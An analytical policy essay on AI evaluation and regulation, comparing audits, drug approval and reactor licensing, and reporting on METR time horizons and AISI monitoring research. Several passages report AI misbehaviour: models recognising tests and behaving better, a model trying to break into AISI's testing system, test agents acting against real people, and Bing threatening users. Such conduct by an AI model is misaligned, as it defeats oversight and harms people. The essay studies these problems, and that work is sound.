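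They proposed four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice. At the second, auditors get more confidential information, rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. The fourth would allow auditors to rule out serious deception by the company. They judged the top two levels not yet feasible and called for research to make them feasible. Unless that research moves quickly, Illinois will require audits before anyone can carry out the most thorough kind.

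Ball is one of the paper's many authors, though he does not necessarily agree with all of it. He had opposed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, partly because its requirements were too vague. Private auditing appeals to some people who distrust early regulation, because auditors can revise their methods faster than a legislature can revise a law. The paper still recommends a body to supervise the auditors, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke their accreditation.

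By the autumn two companies had given outside evaluators access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have much the same access as employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

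No law required either company to do this. New laws may have influenced them somewhat, because Illinois passed its audit law in July and the AI Office's enforcement role began in August. But both companies can also gain customers' trust this way, and they can end or narrow the access if the reports become too embarrassing.

### Evaluations treated as standards

A weak evaluation can do harm if officials mistake it for a standard. In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue that officials are already making this mistake. A formal standard is a technical procedure that experts have agreed on and that a recognised body has usually approved. An AI company, however, can invent its own evaluation, choose which results to advertise and offer them to legislators as evidence about safety. Headlines reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had passed the bar exam, for example, but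 passing the exam is not the same as practising law. Abdu and Jacobs worry that decisions about acceptable risk are moving from public bodies and specialists in each field to the companies that sell AI.

The description of developers' safety claims as primarily marketing fits a company's own benchmark scores better than it fits outside testing, which the code requires on terms a company would not choose for advertising. Signatories must give independent evaluators access to models after release, normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days, and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules.

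Box-ticking is a more immediate danger. Brundage and colleagues name it as a risk for auditing, and much of the European code asks for documents. The AI Office needs staff who can read those documents well enough to reject a bad one. The code's drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the strictest duties, a far lighter load than the thousands of files at the European Chemicals Agency. But they also warned that the Act's computing-power threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, and they wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

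Companies and governments would probably have developed most of the technical methods without these laws, since companies need to know what their models can do and governments worry about weapons. It is less certain that buyers and the public would have learned the results. Ho and colleagues describe an AI start-up that offered a leading American law school a licence for its product under a contract that forbade any "test or review". The school, which had its own experts on AI governance, got the clause removed only in last-minute negotiations. A federal agency buying the same product for high-stakes work would have had to refuse the clause, because government purchasing rules require it to keep the right to test.

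## Whether the historical cases apply to AI assessment

AI may differ from drugs, reactors and cars in ways that make their history a poor guide. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. She concluded that a comparison can be useful even when the two fields differ a good deal, because it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

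### What would end the wait

Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that waiting would leave lawmakers too little time only if three things were true. AI models would have to jump from nearly harmless to capable of catastrophe. They would also have to be out of control, because a developer released them openly or guarded them badly, or because a malicious group built its own. And governments would have to stand by for the 6 to 18 months this took. Ball found the first plausible, since the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the target than on the attacker's skill, but he thought it very unlikely that all three were true.

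The US government's action against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 supports him on the third. But a government that has waited can't develop a science of assessment within weeks, even though it can ban a product that quickly.

Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They wrote that if lawmakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard. They proposed four milestones: a classification of AI's risks, research on how much AI adds to existing risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that these goals are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them, and that existing work arguably meets some already. They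 also noted that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. Those ties don't refute the argument, but the vagueness weakens it, because a policy of waiting has to specify when the waiting should end.

*We need a Science of Evals*, by the evaluator Apollo Research, describes three stages in a field's development. In a young field, researchers explore and define basic terms. In a maturing one, companies, academics and officials informally agree on good practice. A mature field has formal standards and statistical estimates of confidence, and is "ready for law" because people agree on both the tests and the consequences of each result. Apollo placed AI evaluation in the first stage, citing a 2023 study in which small changes to question format moved some models' scores by as much as 76 percentage points.

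Apollo's own example is aviation, which it considers mature from about 1960. But it lists the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 as a middle-stage development, so by its dating a federal law came more than thirty years before the field matured and may have helped it mature.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues accept part of the case for waiting, but only for substantive rules. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a compulsory nutrition label is a process rule. They argue that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban but is a reason to require the label now, because the label produces information.

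One proposal lists 15 process rules for AI. Developers would register their most advanced models with the government, assess the risks, get an outside assessment, and report serious incidents. They would document whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down. Courts could compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors. Without such duties, companies have a reason to keep quiet about dangers. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the document in court.

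Casper and colleagues answer the objection that 15 duties are too many by saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most burdensome of them. That shows rich companies can bear the cost, but not that small ones can. Some people also fear that process rules will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't need protection from information.

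The 1970 law requiring federal agencies to write environmental statements is good historical support for process rules, because it helped bring about the Reactor Safety Study. But *How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) uses the same law as an example of waste. An average statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, and the government has little information on whether the statements are worth the money. These descriptions can both be accurate. The reactor statements led to new science because a court and the Environmental Protection Agency challenged them, while statements that nobody challenges may well be just an expense.

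Casper and colleagues understate the risks of process rules when they call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible". Registration can create unneeded paperwork, and a document that nobody checks can falsely reassure people, as a steamboat inspector's certificate could in 1838. The drug law also suggests that process rules have limits. Companies ran trials of almost every new drug because a substantive rule barred them from selling it otherwise.

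The two camps are now fairly close, at least on process rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, acknowledges that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. It therefore recommends "evidence-generating policy", including whistleblower protection, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harm.

### Whether a test needs a causal theory

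A more basic objection is that no amount of testing can show that an AI model is safe. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, argue that crash tests and drug trials work because a causal theory connects the test with later use. Because force equals mass times acceleration (Newton's second law), a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at any lower speed, where it decelerates less sharply. For drugs, they give the simplified example of a dose that rises with the patient's weight, so researchers know to include patients of different weights in the trial.

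Deep learning, the method behind current AI models, has no such theory. Training adjusts billions of numbers in a model until its answers fit the training data, and nobody can say in advance which features of a question will affect the model's answer. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, some dangerous and some harmless. Every dangerous request happens to contain the word "help". The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asks without using it.

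The history of cars and drugs fits this account poorly. Newton's law was correct, but it did not show that air bags could kill children in slow crashes. Randomised trials need even less theory. Austin Bradford Hill did not have to know how streptomycin worked or which differences between patients mattered, because chance spread those differences across both groups. His result applied to later patients as long as they resembled the ones in the trial.

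A regulator could test the toy in the same spirit by drawing requests at random from those that children really make. Suppose the toy handles 3,000 of them without a dangerous answer. If it really failed once in 1,000 requests, the chance of such a clean run would be:

0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05, or 5 percent

The regulator could then be fairly confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, without knowing how the toy works. A toy that relied on the word "help" would probably fail this test, since children often leave the word out.

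But the method has limits that support Stanovsky and colleagues' argument. Showing a failure rate below one in a million would take about 3 million clean answers. The developer also can't keep adjusting the toy and retesting it on the same 3,000 requests until it passes, because it may then have learned only those. And random sampling gives little protection against someone who searches for the one phrasing that makes the toy fail. Stanovsky and colleagues concede that theories about drugs and cars are imperfect too, but they go too far in claiming that without a theory one cannot be certain about AI "to any extent". A theory matters most for rare disasters and deliberate attacks, which the new AI laws mainly address.

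### Products that can recognise a test

The argument against applying the historical cases to AI is stronger if it relies on two other differences. Unlike a tablet, an AI model can change after it is approved, and it can behave differently because it is being tested.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recalls that Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test ended. The cars did this only because people programmed them to. The essay cites direct evidence that advanced AI models can detect when someone is evaluating them, and warns that they can learn to perform well in tests without anyone telling them to.

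Running more tests does not solve the problem of a model behaving better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 100 real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. Testers will see it misbehave in about one test in 1,000. If they run ten times as many tests, they will measure that rate more precisely, but it will still be a tenth of the rate in real tasks.

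Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has seen models try to cheat. A setup error by AISI had made one hacking test impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and used it to try to get into AISI's testing system. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as minimums because its detection software may miss some.

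The essay on the measurement trap also notes that companies compete on published tests and that test questions leak into training data. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened with GPT-4. A higher score may then mean only that the model has seen the questions before. The essay concludes that every measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. That seems too gloomy, since carmakers have designed cars to pass crash tests for decades and the cars did become safer. A measure can remain useful if the easiest way to do well on it is to make the product better.

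### An FDA for AI

Some people have proposed that a government agency should approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs. *An FDA for AI?*, by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024), lists the conditions that make such approval workable for drugs. The table shows four of them.

| What approval relies on | Drugs | The most capable AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A definite product | The regulator approves a particular molecule | Developers and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools |
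| Known harms | Doctors have measured risks such as liver damage for decades | Some harms may be ones that nobody has imagined |
| Visible tests | Companies register a drug before human trials, and outside experts help with them | Companies share and document their tests unevenly |
| Visible development | Selling an unapproved drug widely is hard to hide | Small developers might escape notice, though large training runs need big data centres |

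If a product keeps changing, it is unclear when a company needs a new approval and whether reports of harm from one version apply to another. The regulator's decision may also come too late. A failed drug does no harm on a shelf, but someone could steal an AI model that its developer has decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether approval should start before a large training run.

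Testers also struggle with unknown harms, because red-teaming is biased towards dangers that people have already thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Regulators would also need many more people. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and there is no comparable workforce for AI.

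Drug regulation itself falls short of the ideal. One study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008 found that after five years, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies. Carpenter and Ezell also stress that the obstacles they list do not prove that approval could never work for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with only a power to remove bad products, and took more than half a century to reach its modern form. It drew on advances in pharmacology and statistics, some of which regulation had encouraged. Carpenter and Ezell's main worry about developing AI regulation this gradually is that the worst harms might be hard to undo.

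### What a science of AI evaluation would need

*Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) drew three lessons from fields such as medicine and transport: measures have to reflect real use, researchers have to keep refining them, and someone has to pay for lasting institutions. The group, which included researchers from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, found that AI evaluation did poorly on the first. By the end of 2023, fewer than 6 percent of evaluations of generative AI took account of how people interact with it.

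They would compare tests before release with what happens afterwards. For example, if code written by an AI model passes every test but programmers often misunderstand it, testers should start checking whether people can read it. Medicine already works this way. Reports of heart inflammation after Covid vaccination led American officials to issue a warning and adjust the recommended doses for boys and young men aged 12 to 17. The US standards institute found in March 2026 that monitoring AI after release was still underdeveloped, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

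Good evaluation is also getting expensive. In 2022, running one public set of tests once on 30 models took 20,000 hours of processor time and cost $38,000 in fees, even though two companies gave free access to their models. Researchers could run earlier tests on a laptop in a few hours.

### The state of AI testing in late 2026

Testers have better tools than they had when the AI Act passed, but the models have improved faster. METR measures a model by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled person. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the model could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, so the tests could barely distinguish one level of ability from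 another.

METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached as much as 27 hours. It also reported that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. At that doubling rate, the margin of error in March was equal to about 13 months of progress.

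AISI has similar worries about oversight. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in December that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers poorly understand their limits. A regulator would therefore struggle to set a pass mark for a monitor.

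Testing AI can itself do harm, and reactor engineers had faced a similar problem. In August AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. It paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and added live monitoring before resuming most of its work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Ball's routes to catastrophe concerned models that developers had released or that people misused, but this incident happened in a government laboratory that was trying to measure the danger.

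Outside evaluators now see more, but they can't always publish it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assesses how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but other researchers can't check them without the evidence, which makes it harder for the field to correct its mistakes.

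### Seven years and 3.6 months

The earlier laws that led to a usable method took 7 to about 20 years to do so. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in one year, a hundredfold in two, and more than ten millionfold in seven. The seven-year figure is unreliable, since the trend may slow or the measure may stop making sense. But models could change enormously during even a two-year wait for a standard.

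The same arithmetic weakens Ball's argument about timing. He allowed governments 6 to 18 months to notice a danger and respond. At the current rate, time horizons grow about threefold in 6 months and 32-fold in 18, so the models lawmakers end up regulating could be very different from the ones that alarmed them. This growth also weakens the case for writing particular tests into law, because a test may be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

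METR's experience suggests that a law could reduce the problem by fixing how evaluators choose, run and check tests while letting them replace the tasks. When METR ran out of hard tasks, it kept its basic method, which is to time skilled people on a task and see whether a model can do it. The FDA's 1970 rule similarly described a well-controlled study without prescribing a trial for each disease.

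But replacing the tasks will get harder. If the trend continues for another year, METR will need tasks that take a skilled person about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Timing people on many such tasks would be slow and costly, and Cotra notes that METR already had to estimate the times for many of its longest tasks. METR has asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

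### The five conditions applied to AI

AI has a partial method of assessment, as drugs did in 1962, although specialists agree on it much less. Europe and several American states have put at least some of the burden of proof on developers. AI meets the other three conditions less well. In most places a company may release a model without anyone else having to accept its evidence. The European AI Office can reject weak evidence, but its full powers are only months old. METR and Apollo can criticise a company but cannot stop a release.

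The organisations with the money and expertise often lack the legal power. AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, but it cannot order a company to do anything and does not want to. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI hopes to work with companies on good practice that could later inform formal standards. Apollo recommended the same order. The Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests a risk in this approach, because research on emergency cooling fell behind while licences did not depend on the results.

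If AI resembles the earlier cases, people who want science first should still accept process rules now, along with public money for testing and a right for outsiders to see the evidence. They could ask for protections in return. Dickinson and Frazier suggest a *sunset clause*, under which a law expires unless lawmakers renew it, and a *sunrise clause*, under which it takes effect only when the agency can enforce it. A sunrise clause needs a budget and a deadline, because otherwise a government that dislikes the law can block it by never hiring the staff.

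People who want to legislate first should accept that today's pass marks are provisional. The essay on the measurement trap proposes that each test expire unless somebody shows it still measures what it is supposed to. Regulators could also waive a test that does not suit a particular model, as the FDA could under its 1970 rule, provided they publish their reasons.

Some substantive rules can work before good tests exist. Stanovsky and colleagues would require a person to oversee every AI decision in dangerous uses, such as medical devices, however well the model did in tests. Empty land around the first reactors similarly protected people without anyone having to know the odds of an accident. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that a tired supervisor may approve everything. Human oversight will also become harder as AI agents do longer tasks.

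The two sides would still disagree about a model whose test results are unclear. The drug law keeps an unproven product off the market, while the chemicals law of 1976 usually left one on sale. A developer could compromise by releasing the model to a small group first and expanding only if the evidence is good, much as drug trials move from dozens of patients to thousands. That would help with harms that appear early and the developer can reverse. It would do little about a stolen model, or one that behaves well until it has more users.
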